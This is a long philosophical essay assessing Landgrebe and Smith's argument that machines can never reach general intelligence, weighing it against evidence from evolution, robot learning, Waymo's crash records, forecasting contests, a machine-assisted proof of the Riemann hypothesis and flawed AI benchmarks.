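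The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose tried to prove that people differ from machines in this way. They argued that every consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system has a statement, its Gödel sentence, that the system cannot prove but that people can see is true. If a machine can know only what some such system can prove, no machine can know everything that people can. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* calls the premise about people problematic, because we may not always be able to see that the statement is true. But Lucas and Penrose did at least identify something that people can supposedly do and machines can't, and they gave a reason why no machine could do it.

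Simon observes that Landgrebe and Smith's argument is independent of Lucas and Penrose's argument about Gödel sentences. Even if Lucas and Penrose are right, coping with people or the weather might require only computable abilities. Landgrebe and Smith could claim that brains cope using uncomputable processes, which would be a real difference between organisms and computers. Their 2026 paper does not claim that the dynamics of complex systems are uncomputable.

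Landgrebe and Smith do argue for part of the asymmetry. Engineers have to produce their machines, while nobody had to design Anna's brain, so ignorance of how brains work hinders engineers but not Anna. This is a good reason to expect that building an AGI by copying a brain will be very hard. But (2′) is about what a finished machine needs to cope with the world, and they assume that part. To defend it, they would have to find something that organisms get from evolution or their bodies, or that training on past data can never supply, and show that no machine could cope without it.

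## The defence from evolution, bodies and practical skill

If people and animals cope with complex systems without adequate and synoptic models, something else must explain how they do it. Landgrebe and Smith suggest in different places that evolution adapted organisms to changing surroundings, that perception connects them directly to the world, and that much human skill is unconscious. Any of these could support (2′), the claim that a machine needs a model to cope, but only if no machine could have the same advantage or cope without it.

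### What evolution explains

Landgrebe and Smith sum up the appeal to evolution: "We have evolved, in brief, to cope." This is surely true, but it explains where our ability to cope came from, not how it works, so it gives no reason to think that a machine would lack it.

Natural selection has the same limitation that Landgrebe and Smith find damaging in machine learning. It can favour only what worked in the past, which may fail when conditions change. Far more species have died out than are alive today. Yet selection among ancestors who never saw a staircase or a telephone led to people who use both. A process that draws only on past cases can therefore produce something that copes with new ones.

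Crows and people came into existence although nobody had a mathematical model of either. That refutes the general principle that an intelligent system can arise only if someone has a model of one. Landgrebe and Smith don't hold this principle. In 2024 they asked whether people can create intelligence without mathematics, answered "Certainly", and gave conceiving children as one way. Premises A2 and B1 of their argument are only about engineers. But the principle would have been a good reason to believe those premises, and without it Landgrebe and Smith need another reason.

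A small calculation shows how selection can do without a model. Suppose a device has 20 switches and works properly in only one of their 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings. Someone who tries settings at random will need about a million attempts on average. Now suppose that each correct switch makes the device work slightly better. Someone can then flip one switch at random, keep the change if the device improves, and undo it if not. When k switches are wrong, the chance of picking one of them is k/20, so the next improvement takes 20/k attempts on average. From a start with ten wrong switches, the expected total is

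20/1 + 20/2 + … + 20/10 ≈ 59 attempts.

The person never has to know what any of the switches does.

Nobody knows how far intelligence can improve by such small, separate steps. Evolution also took billions of years and happened across a whole planet. Landgrebe and Smith stress that evolution involved a huge number of interacting complex systems, and that no engineer could set up anything like it. They may be right, but a shortage of time and space is a practical obstacle, and they claim that the obstacle is mathematical.

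### Artefacts that could evolve

Schulz and Hastings agree that nobody can design an emulation of the human brain as a complete engineered system. They suggest that engineers might instead build artefacts that copy themselves with small variations, so that intelligence could evolve by selection. They define an "evolutionary machine" as the offspring of a line of machines that arose through replication, mutation and survival. Space engineers already discuss self-copying machines, with 3-D printing as the key technology, and regard their possible evolution as a risk to prevent. Schulz and Hastings admit that it takes some imagination to picture machines taking over the production of computer chips, and that intelligence would be unlikely to evolve this way and would take a long time if it did. But if intelligence could evolve this way at all, they say, Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that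 AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that a machine cannot evolve, because engineers build it from a model with a constant phase space. They added that nobody could engineer an evolutionary process, since nobody has a mathematical model of how evolution works. The second point fails because people can start a process they cannot model. The Illinois maize breeders, for example, began before biologists had rediscovered Mendel's laws.

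The point about phase space is true of the engineers' model, but not necessarily of everything that comes from the machine. The model lists the states of the first machine as the engineers designed it. If that machine makes imperfect copies of itself from whatever materials it finds, later copies may have parts and states that the model doesn't list.

The number of bits inside a computer does stay the same, but a system running on it can still learn. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026), a paper from Apple, describes how a general AI program, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, controlled a simulated robot with two arms. The researchers gave it an empty folder for notes and code, and its parameters never changed. In one task, the robot had to take a Mahjong tile from a stack and stand it at the end of a row. Nobody told the program that the tile had to be the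 right way up. It worked this out by comparing the last camera picture from a failed attempt with one from a successful attempt, and after some more practice its success rate in new layouts rose from 10% to 100%.

Across 42 tasks, practice raised the program's success rate in new layouts from 26.4% to 84.1%. These figures somewhat overstate the program's performance, because the researchers ran the practice five times for each task and tested only the best result. Still, the computer had the same possible states before and after practice, so a fixed phase space does not prevent a machine from learning a rule that no engineer gave it.

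Schulz and Hastings also mention DishBrain, a dish of about 800,000 human nerve cells that researchers trained to play the video game *Pong*. DishBrain is awkward for Landgrebe and Smith's claim that even a device not yet invented would have to be a logic system, because its cells are as complex as any others. Landgrebe and Smith could deny that a dish of living cells is a machine, and playing *Pong* is also far simpler than coping with the human world.

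### Coupling with the world

In 1979 the psychologist James Gibson argued that animals directly perceive what they need in order to act, without first building a mental picture of their surroundings. Van Gelder, who used the Watt governor as an example, later described thinking as continuous mutual adjustment between brain, body and world. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* places Landgrebe and Smith in this tradition. On Simon's reading, they hold that people cope because they are dynamically coupled to the systems around them, and that nobody can model these couplings well enough to reproduce them in a computer. He adds that they spend more effort refuting the rival view than developing their own.

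A fielder catching a high ball shows how coupling can replace prediction. Suppose the ball starts and lands at eye level, has horizontal speed v and stays in the air for a time T. Ignoring air resistance, its height after a time t is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). For someone standing at the landing point, the ball's angle α above the horizon therefore satisfies

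tan α = ½gt(T − t) / [v(T − t)] = gt / (2v),

which grows at a steady rate. If tan α grows faster and faster, the ball will land behind the fielder. If its growth slows, the ball will land in front. By running backwards or forwards to keep the rate steady, the fielder arrives where the ball comes down without working out its speed or where it will land. If a gust of wind moves the ball, the fielder simply goes on correcting.

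So someone who is coupled to a system in the right way may not need a model of the whole system. But a robot with a camera and wheels could follow the same rule, which takes only a short calculation. Coupling would support (2′) only if organisms alone could have it.

Landgrebe and Smith gave a possible reason in 2024. They wrote that people's immediate access to the world, above all through perception, gives them the flexibility to deal with its unpredictability, while an artificial agent has only "mediated access". It isn't clear what the difference is. Light from Ben's face reaches Anna's brain through her eyes and nerves, much as it reaches a program through a camera and a cable. Landgrebe and Smith may mean that only a conscious being really perceives anything, but their definition of AGI requires only that a machine cope with the world.

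Simon points out that computers can run many of the models this tradition has inspired, such as the Hopfield network, which settles into one of its stored patterns as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. He limits his claim to intelligence, and says that digestion and the immune system may be coupled to the world without being computers. A follower of Gibson would object that intelligence grows out of bodily skill, so the two are hard to separate. That is a fair criticism of Simon, but it doesn't show that a computer couldn't control a skilled body.

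### Complexity is not enough

Simon also asks why complexity should help anyone to cope. As he reads Landgrebe and Smith, people ultimately do well because of chaotic activity that looks like noise from a computational point of view. He answers that being complex and chaotic is not enough for long survival, and gives a hurricane as his example. A hurricane draws energy from a warm sea, as an animal draws energy from food, and small disturbances can change its path. But it does nothing to save itself when it drifts over land and loses its supply of energy.

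This is a strong point against any attempt to explain coping by complexity alone. Simon then says that people must be able to "harness the wind", and that the best explanation he can find is that their parts came to work together as nodes in a computation. This is less convincing, because harnessing complexity could be computation but he hasn't shown that it must be. A keel helps a boat use the wind without computing anything, and the lack of a better explanation may only mean that nobody has thought of one.

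Defenders could instead claim that complexity is necessary for intelligence, even if it isn't sufficient. Simon considered this in his 2023 review and replied that digital systems can be complex too. Besides the features of networks in training described earlier, he mentioned two that remain after training. Different layers of a network do different jobs, which resembles element-dependent interaction. Language models also use attention, which adjusts how much each word counts according to the words around it, and he compared this to context dependence.

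The comparison with attention is weak. For Landgrebe and Smith, context dependence includes a shifting border between a system and its surroundings, and attention does not move the network's border. But they would also have to show that intelligence requires all these properties. Simon notes that it is uncertain whether the brain is chaotic when it works best, or only close to chaos. If it is only close, chaos can hardly be what makes people intelligent.

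### Skills that people cannot put into words

Landgrebe and Smith make a more specific argument from practical skill. *LLMs and practical knowledge* (Smith 2024) begins with a bet that the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk, who had predicted that AI would be cleverer than the cleverest human by 2025. Marcus listed things ordinary people can do that he said AI would still be unable to do at the end of that year, such as riding a mountain bike along forest trails, keeping children safe in an unfamiliar home and looking after an elderly person.

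These tasks require "knowing how", which people show in what they do but often cannot state. English speakers, for example, pronounce "th" differently in "this" and "thing", but few could give the rule or have even noticed the difference. Smith relies mainly on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who called such knowledge tacit. A blind man using a stick attends to the pavement rather than the stick, and trainee radiologists gradually learn to see structures in an X-ray as they listen to an expert describe them. Since performers can never fully know the rules of their skill, pupils have to learn by doing, in personal contact with a master.

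In 2025, Landgrebe and Smith added a discussion of practical knowledge, or "knowing how", to the second edition of their book and complained that the AI community ignores the topic. In 2026, they wrote that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness, dominates human behaviour and forms the basis of cognitive intelligence. They concluded that machines can't acquire it because "no pertinent training data could ever be made available".

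If people can't state the rules, a programmer who has to write them down has a serious problem. This matters much less for machine learning, where the engineers don't write the rules and usually can't state them afterwards either. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, finds strong similarities between tacit knowing and neural networks, so in that paper Polanyi's ideas even support the comparison with machines. Smith himself concludes that AI based on a "purely rational and discursive" conception of knowledge will fail, but few people would now describe a neural network in those terms.

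Smith also makes a separate argument about data. He says that a machine facing tasks like those on Marcus's list "would have to predict how complex systems will behave". He argues that this would require representative data, which nobody could collect because complex systems have no regular distribution to collect it from. This argument repeats (2′), and it appeared in the same year that Landgrebe and Smith disowned the Coping Argument.

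The claim about prediction is harder to assess because a footnote to the paper defines "predicting" to include "generating", so that a chatbot's reply counts as a prediction. In that sense, a robot on a bicycle makes a prediction whenever it turns the handlebars, and it can do so without forecasting what lies round the next bend. If "predicting" means forecasting the trail, the robot would be unable to do it, but so would any human cyclist.

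### Robots that learn by imitation and practice

Robots that only imitate recorded demonstrations often do badly in unfamiliar conditions, as Smith would expect. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a set of standard tests for real robots, an imitation program called ACT succeeded in 18% of trials in familiar conditions and 8% in unfamiliar ones. The robots in *KnowDemo* (2026) learned from simulated demonstrations based on videos of people, and succeeded in 50% to 70% of attempts at tasks such as pushing doors and putting away fruit. Some attempts failed when a microwave or cabinet was far from its position in the demonstrations.

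Newer methods cope better with such changes. *WLA³* (2026) reports an average success rate of 81.9% on six tasks with new object positions, lighting or backgrounds. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the company Physical Intelligence concedes that earlier robot programs could barely combine their skills in new ways. Its new program learned from demonstrations, failed attempts and videos of people. The program then used a robot to fold a T-shirt, although its training data had no examples of that robot folding laundry. It did so as well as expert human operators controlling that robot for the first time.

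Robots can also produce their own data. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), average success on five tasks rose from 41.3% to 76.0% after the robot made 20 attempts of its own, and to 85.3% after 20 more. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that takes a carrot off a moving conveyor belt. In unfamiliar conditions, such as when the carrot was near the limit of the robot's reach, learning by trial and error raised its successes from 8 in 25 to 17 in 25. *RL-100* (2025) combined imitation with practice on real robots, which then succeeded every time on eight tasks and worked in a shopping mall for seven hours without retraining.

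A robot that learns by trying a task generates its own data, which directly answers the claim that pertinent data could never exist. A video of a cyclist doesn't record what the cyclist's muscles and inner ear sense, but a robot doesn't need that recording if it can try the task and learn from its own sensors, much as Smith's apprentices learn by doing.

The most surprising results come from robots that had no training for their tasks. Bagherieh and colleagues connected Claude Opus 5.5 to a real robot arm without giving it demonstrations or ready-made skills for grasping or pushing. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on twelve tasks, while two programs trained specially for robots succeeded in 49 and 30. Part of this lead came from a function that let it restart the arm after a collision, which the other two lacked. Without that function, it still succeeded in 94 trials.

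In a separate demonstration, the arm was four centimetres too short to reach the cap of a mustard bottle. The program used a wooden spoon to tip the bottle towards the arm, then picked it up by the cap. Bagherieh and colleagues compare this kind of tool use to New Caledonian crows choosing sticks long enough to reach food. The program's solution looks very much like what Landgrebe and Smith call intelligence, a suitable response to a new situation without trial and error. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the program had learned from an enormous amount of text and pictures, so the trick may have been less new to it than it seems.

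One experiment supports Smith's view that words leave out much of practical knowledge. When the researchers gave the program written descriptions of what the cameras saw instead of the pictures, its success in simulation fell from 75.8% to 36.8%. But a machine doesn't have to work from words alone, and some practical knowledge could be written down. After practice, a robot that could keep only written notes did almost as well as one that could also keep code, and weaker AI programs improved when they received the folder that Claude Opus 5.5 had compiled.

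None of these robots rode a mountain bike or looked after a child. In its successful trials, the arm took 280 seconds on average and spent 211 of them waiting for the program to compute what to do next. Someone looking after a toddler often has to react much faster. The program also could not change a movement once it had begun, so it worked mostly with objects that stayed still. The carrot on the conveyor belt is better evidence for tasks that need constant, rapid adjustment, but the robot still failed there in 8 of 25 unfamiliar trials.

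### What would make the defence succeed

To save (2′), Landgrebe and Smith would need evidence that the coupling between organisms and their surroundings does something that no computation could do. The idea is not absurd, since *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* cites a 1981 proof by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that a wave equation can have a solution no computer can calculate, even when its starting conditions are computable. But nobody has shown that brains or bodies use anything like this, or that people would cope less well if they used a computable approximation.

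Suppose physiologists found that a certain loop between the inner ear and the muscles keeps cyclists upright, and that riders fell off whenever a digital device replaced part of it. This would support Landgrebe and Smith's argument, but a better device might still work, so they would also need a theoretical reason why none could. The available evidence from replacing parts of the body suggests that digital devices can work. Cochlear implants use digital processors to turn sound into electrical pulses, and many deaf people can follow a conversation with them. However, an implant replaces only part of a sense organ, and the listener still supplies the rest of the skill.

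Landgrebe and Smith would also have to withdraw their 2026 concession that a complex system's dynamics may be computable once they are known. Engineers might never discover the dynamics of a coupling, but the robots that learned by practice got better at their tasks without anyone knowing how people do them.

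## The defence that machines only repeat patterns, and the record of machines in use

Landgrebe and Smith can accept that robots improve with practice and still deny that any machine copes with something new. In 2024 they wrote that ChatGPT reproduces the most frequent patterns in its training text, so it can respond only to prompts about what that text contains, though they admitted that this gives it a very large repertoire. On this view, a machine is useful while the world resembles its past, but fails in situations that nobody prepared it for, where people succeed.

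### Scheler's definition of intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith take their definition of intelligence from Max Scheler. For Scheler, a living organism behaves intelligently when it responds in a meaningful and appropriate way to a new situation, one typical neither of its species nor of that individual. The response must be sudden, without trial and error, and independent of earlier attempts to solve the problem. Scheler adds that instinct determines the solution, but Landgrebe and Smith make no further use of this condition. They argue that AlphaGo is not more intelligent than people by this standard because, although it plays Go better, it cannot find new solutions to problems it has not met before.

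Their definition of AGI sets a different standard. A machine that coped with the human world about as well as people do would be an AGI even if it had learned everything by trial and error. Scheler also mentions only living organisms, which would exclude machines before anyone had tested one. It is fairer to ignore that restriction and ask whether a machine could meet the other conditions.

Landgrebe and Smith doubt this partly because there are so many possible conversations. After a few exchanges, they say, a conversation could have taken more courses than there are stars in our galaxy, so nobody can collect training material for all of them. The arithmetic is right. If every remark allowed just ten sensible replies, eleven replies would give 10¹¹ possible conversations, roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way. But Anna hasn't heard all those conversations either. Chess programs also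 play well in positions nobody has reached before, because different positions have features in common. Chess has fixed rules, though, and Landgrebe and Smith deny that conversation is regular enough for a program to learn.

### The argument from changing data

In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith stated this worry in the language of statistical learning theory. Suppose a program f receives inputs xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ, and ℓ measures how bad each of its own answers is. Its average error over n past cases is the empirical risk:

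R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Its users care about the true risk, the average error to expect over everything that the source of the cases, D, might produce:

R(f) = E_D[ℓ(f(x), y)].

If past and future cases come from the same source, engineers can estimate the true risk by testing the program on cases they held back from training. But suppose the training cases come from D₀ and the later ones from D₁. Landgrebe and Smith write the troublesome condition as

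D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀,

which means that use brings cases that training did not cover. A small empirical risk then guarantees nothing about later performance. They claim that this condition always holds for human intelligence and its surroundings, because both are non-ergodic.

The last step doesn't follow. In Ole Peters's gamble, a player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the coin and the two factors stay the same. A program that has learned the odds from a hundred rounds will predict the factors in the next hundred just as well. The argument therefore works only if the rules themselves change, which is a stronger condition than non-ergodicity. People's habits and surroundings do change, so Landgrebe and Smith can still say that a program's training will never cover everything.

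How much damage this does depends on how many cases are new. Suppose a program gets 2% of familiar cases wrong, and one case in twenty is of a kind it has never met. Even if it fails on every one of those, its overall error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.9%.

That would be good enough for some jobs, but in others a single mistake could kill someone. Nobody knows beforehand how many new cases there will be.

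People have no guarantee either. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that past experience never proves that the future will resemble it. Bertrand Russell's example was a chicken whose owner feeds it every day until he wrings its neck. Anna's knowledge of her brother also comes from the past, and he may do something tomorrow he has never done before.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that brains can respond suitably to new situations without any preparation. People often do, but their success isn't guaranteed. The question for machines is likewise how often they succeed when conditions change, and we can find out only from a record of their performance.

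### Driverless cars in San Francisco

Such a record now exists for Landgrebe and Smith's 2021 example of a car driving itself through downtown San Francisco. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis there with nobody at the wheel.

By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Over the same distance in the same areas, average human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes in which someone was hurt. Waymo's cars had about 180, or 82% fewer, counting crashes whoever was at fault. They had about 3 crashes with serious injuries, compared with 58 expected of human drivers. The number of injury crashes per million miles varied by city:

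| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

A company's figures about its own product are worth checking. Waymo raised the human injury-crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have had 74% fewer injury crashes.

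Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, made their own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver, and removed duplicates and scrapes too minor for a person to report. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds. In San Francisco, they had only 35% fewer reportable crashes, and in a small sample from Austin they had 4% more.

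The comparison has limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the IIHS study did not cover freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, and that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can get hurt. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo also employs people who can give a car guidance remotely when its software cannot work out how to proceed.

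Even so, these cars deal with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers all day. Their software forecasts where nearby people may go in the next few seconds, but nobody could use it to emulate a pedestrian. As with the glider, either (2′) or the impossibility premise must be false.

Nobody can give these cars the proof-like reliability that Landgrebe and Smith demanded on page 179 of their book, but human drivers can't be proven safe either. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road-safety offices, sees a similar double standard among the public. He said in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record.

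### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's cars have done much worse with closed freeway lanes. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from all the state's freeways. The company also stopped its driverless freeway trips elsewhere.

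Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It had paused freeway trips in May and reported more than a dozen earlier incursions to the federal government in June (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News) describes cars driving past signs that said a ramp was closed. After freeway trips resumed, eleven more incidents occurred between 1 October and 9 November. The company recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars and had no remedy yet except keeping them off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A second recall, for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, already had a fix.

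These failures support Landgrebe and Smith's argument. A person who sees cones, lorries and people in bright jackets usually understands that the lane is closed, even if the arrangement is unfamiliar. Waymo's cars sometimes failed to recognise this, even after engineers had worked on the problem. The comparison on surface streets doesn't offset these failures, because it excludes freeways.

However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Waymo said the eleven incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake, and hundreds of people die in American work-zone crashes every year, but none of these reports compares how often human drivers and Waymo's cars drive into closed lanes. The failures also concern one company's cars in one year. They show that good performance in town did not carry over to closed freeway lanes, but they don't rule out a machine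 that could handle them.

### Conversations with strangers

In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that chatbots can react to what people type but cannot take part in conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested how well chatbots imitate people. They used the three-person version of Turing's test. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person.

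Jones and Bergen told some of the programs to play a shy young person who knew internet culture. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had those instructions, interrogators took it for the person 73% of the time. A program indistinguishable from people would score 50%, so interrogators picked GPT-4.5 more often than the actual humans. Without the instructions, it scored 36%. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's words into questions, scored 23%.

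Most of GPT-4.5's conversations with the interrogators had probably never taken place before, so they would soon have noticed a program that could only reproduce stretches of its training text. But five minutes with a stranger is a modest task, and interrogators misjudged even ELIZA, a very simple program, nearly a quarter of the time. The experiment did not test Landgrebe and Smith's claim that a chatbot cannot sustain a conversation that meets a person's psychologically demanding needs. Anna's evening with Ben after he has lost his job is harder than anything Jones and Bergen asked of GPT-4.5.

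### Forecasting events that have not happened

Landgrebe and Smith suspect that machines often do well on tests because their training data contain the answers. That cannot happen in a forecasting contest, where nobody knows the answers yet. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best programs. In spring 2026, for example, it asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

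The professionals won clearly at first. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives their average lead per question in each round:

| Round | Professionals' lead (points) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The last lead is far too small to distinguish from luck. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear in more than nine rounds out of ten. One team could still be better, since scores vary so much from question to question that a real difference could go unnoticed. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual program.

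Other comparisons support the same conclusion. *Forecasting Research Institute's AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares programs with people who have exceptional forecasting records. The institute had last asked those people for predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how well they would do now. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, having written a year earlier that they could not compete with them. On 20 August a program was leading the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second.

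Car sales and elections depend on human societies, which Landgrebe and Smith count among the most complex systems. Neither people nor machines can forecast them well in the demanding sense of "cope" that Simon described. But the argument from changing data gives no reason to expect machines to do about as well as the best human forecasters in a world that keeps changing. The programs rely on news that people gather and write, but so do the professionals.

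### A proof that was in nobody's training data

In their latest paper, finished on 9 October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail on fresh tests because they cannot cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training material. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

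Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. In one form, it limits how irregular the prime numbers can be by stating that the number of primes up to x never differs from a well-known smooth estimate by more than a constant times √x × log x. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

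Nobody had found a proof in the 167 years since Riemann proposed the hypothesis, so Claude cannot have copied one from its training text. Its part in the work is strong evidence that such programs can do more than repeat their training text. Landgrebe and Smith could object that the proof combines known methods, but most human proofs do too.

They could also credit people with the proof. In 2024 they wrote that people are as responsible for what a machine-learning program produces as for Cologne Cathedral. Alpöge did guide the approach, so the proof is not the work of a machine alone. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge said "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The cathedral's architects also knew what they wanted to build, whereas nobody at Anthropic had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to put into Claude.

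The proof also counts against the impossibility premise only if mathematics is a complex system, and by Landgrebe and Smith's list it isn't. Prime numbers need no supply of energy, no forces act on them, and a theorem doesn't change when another person joins the discussion. Rapaport quotes the book as saying that logic systems have "strict rules", and a proof in Lean follows such rules. The discovery therefore doesn't show that a machine can cope with a complex system, so it doesn't count against (1) or (2′).

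A program working in Lean can also find out at once whether a step is valid, and a valid step stays valid. Anna has no such definite test when she tries to comfort Ben, and a remark that helps him today may annoy him next week.

The proof does bear on premise A2, that only an emulation of the brain could have an intelligence comparable to ours. Mathematicians' brains are complex systems, and proofs are among the most admired things they produce. Alpöge and Claude produced this one without anyone modelling a mathematician's brain. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that mathematics is a special case where emulation is unnecessary, but they would then need to say which other human abilities are too.

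### What is wrong with the benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith give good reasons to be cautious about treating high scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as evidence that machines are becoming generally intelligent, as many people do. One of their main examples is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real software problems. A program has to repair the code, and automatic tests check the repair. The best programs scored near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people checked by hand.

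In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting this score. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong program kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct repairs. Programs from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions without searching, which suggests they had seen those solutions in training. Leading programs scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of problems designed to prevent this, when it appeared in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder.

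Solutions in the training data make a program look more capable than it is, while tests that reject correct repairs make it look less capable. About 82 of the 138 problems had flaws, and a program that failed them may have been able to do the work.

Leaderboards based on human votes also have faults. Some companies privately tested many versions of a program on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. If a company tests ten equally good versions, the best score will on average exceed their true level by about 1.5 times the typical random error of one score. Landgrebe and Smith connect such problems with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

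They also cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which researchers at Apple gave "reasoning" programs puzzles of increasing size and found that their success collapsed beyond a certain point. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Moving n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. Most people would also make a mistake writing out all those moves, so the collapse alone doesn't distinguish machines from people.

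Landgrebe and Smith claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but they admit that none of this proves it. A flawed benchmark shows only that one test cannot establish a certain ability. They conclude that the flaws weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but give no reason to think it impossible. This is fair, and many critics of AI are unwilling to make this concession.

Their criticisms are much weaker against the other evidence. The critics want tests that use material developers could not have trained on, are continually renewed, and are hard to optimise for. Forecasting contests meet the first two conditions, and the obvious way to optimise for them is to forecast better. City streets also present new situations every day, although Waymo chooses which streets its cars use.

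### Coping with some things and with everything

A defender can accept all these results and still say that no machine matches people in general. No system described here both drives taxis, as Waymo's cars do, and forecasts events, as the programs in the Metaculus contests do. IIHS also notes that nobody has built a car that can drive itself under all conditions. Anna can drive to Ben's flat, notice a smell of gas in the hall, get everyone out, and remember that Ben hates being fussed over. No machine in these records was tested on that combination.

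So machines can handle some complex systems about as well as people, or better. To show that a machine can handle the whole human world, researchers would have to test it across the range of things people do, including looking after children and forming long relationships in which people come to depend on each other. Separate successes by different machines are not enough, because part of human skill is knowing which ability a situation calls for.

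This gap doesn't support (2′), but it does support the weaker claim that machines cope only in areas where engineers have found a suitable regularity or collected enough examples. The range of these areas has grown quickly, and general-purpose programs like Claude now work in several of them. Landgrebe and Smith need a reason why that range must stop growing before it covers what people do.

### Definitions that would exclude people

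They could look for that reason in Scheler's definition, by insisting that intelligence requires a sudden, fitting response to a new situation without trial and error. Waymo's cars learned from millions of miles of driving, so by that standard their skill would not count as intelligent.

Much of what people do wouldn't count as intelligent by Scheler's definition either. Children learn to walk by trial and error. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, announced a proof in 1993, and needed another year to repair a gap in it. Perhaps only a few moments in those years would count. Anna also comforts Ben by trial and error, and this is clearly coping, which Landgrebe and Smith accept as a standard in their definition of AGI.

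A less strict definition could allow earlier learning and require only that the first response to this particular situation be a good one. Anna would then often qualify, and so would some machines, such as the robot arm that used a wooden spoon to reach a mustard bottle, unless its training had already included something similar. Whether it had depends on how narrowly we describe the situation. The robot may never have tipped that bottle with that spoon, but its training text surely mentions people using sticks to reach things. Likewise, Ben has never lost this job before, but Anna has known other people who lost theirs. If we described the machine's situations broadly and Anna's narrowly, she would look original and the machine repetitive, whatever either of them did.

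Landgrebe and Smith sometimes argue instead that language models don't understand what they produce, and that machines have no consciousness and can never have a will. They may be right, but a driverless taxi that avoids a child in the road has coped with the situation whether or not it understands what a child is.
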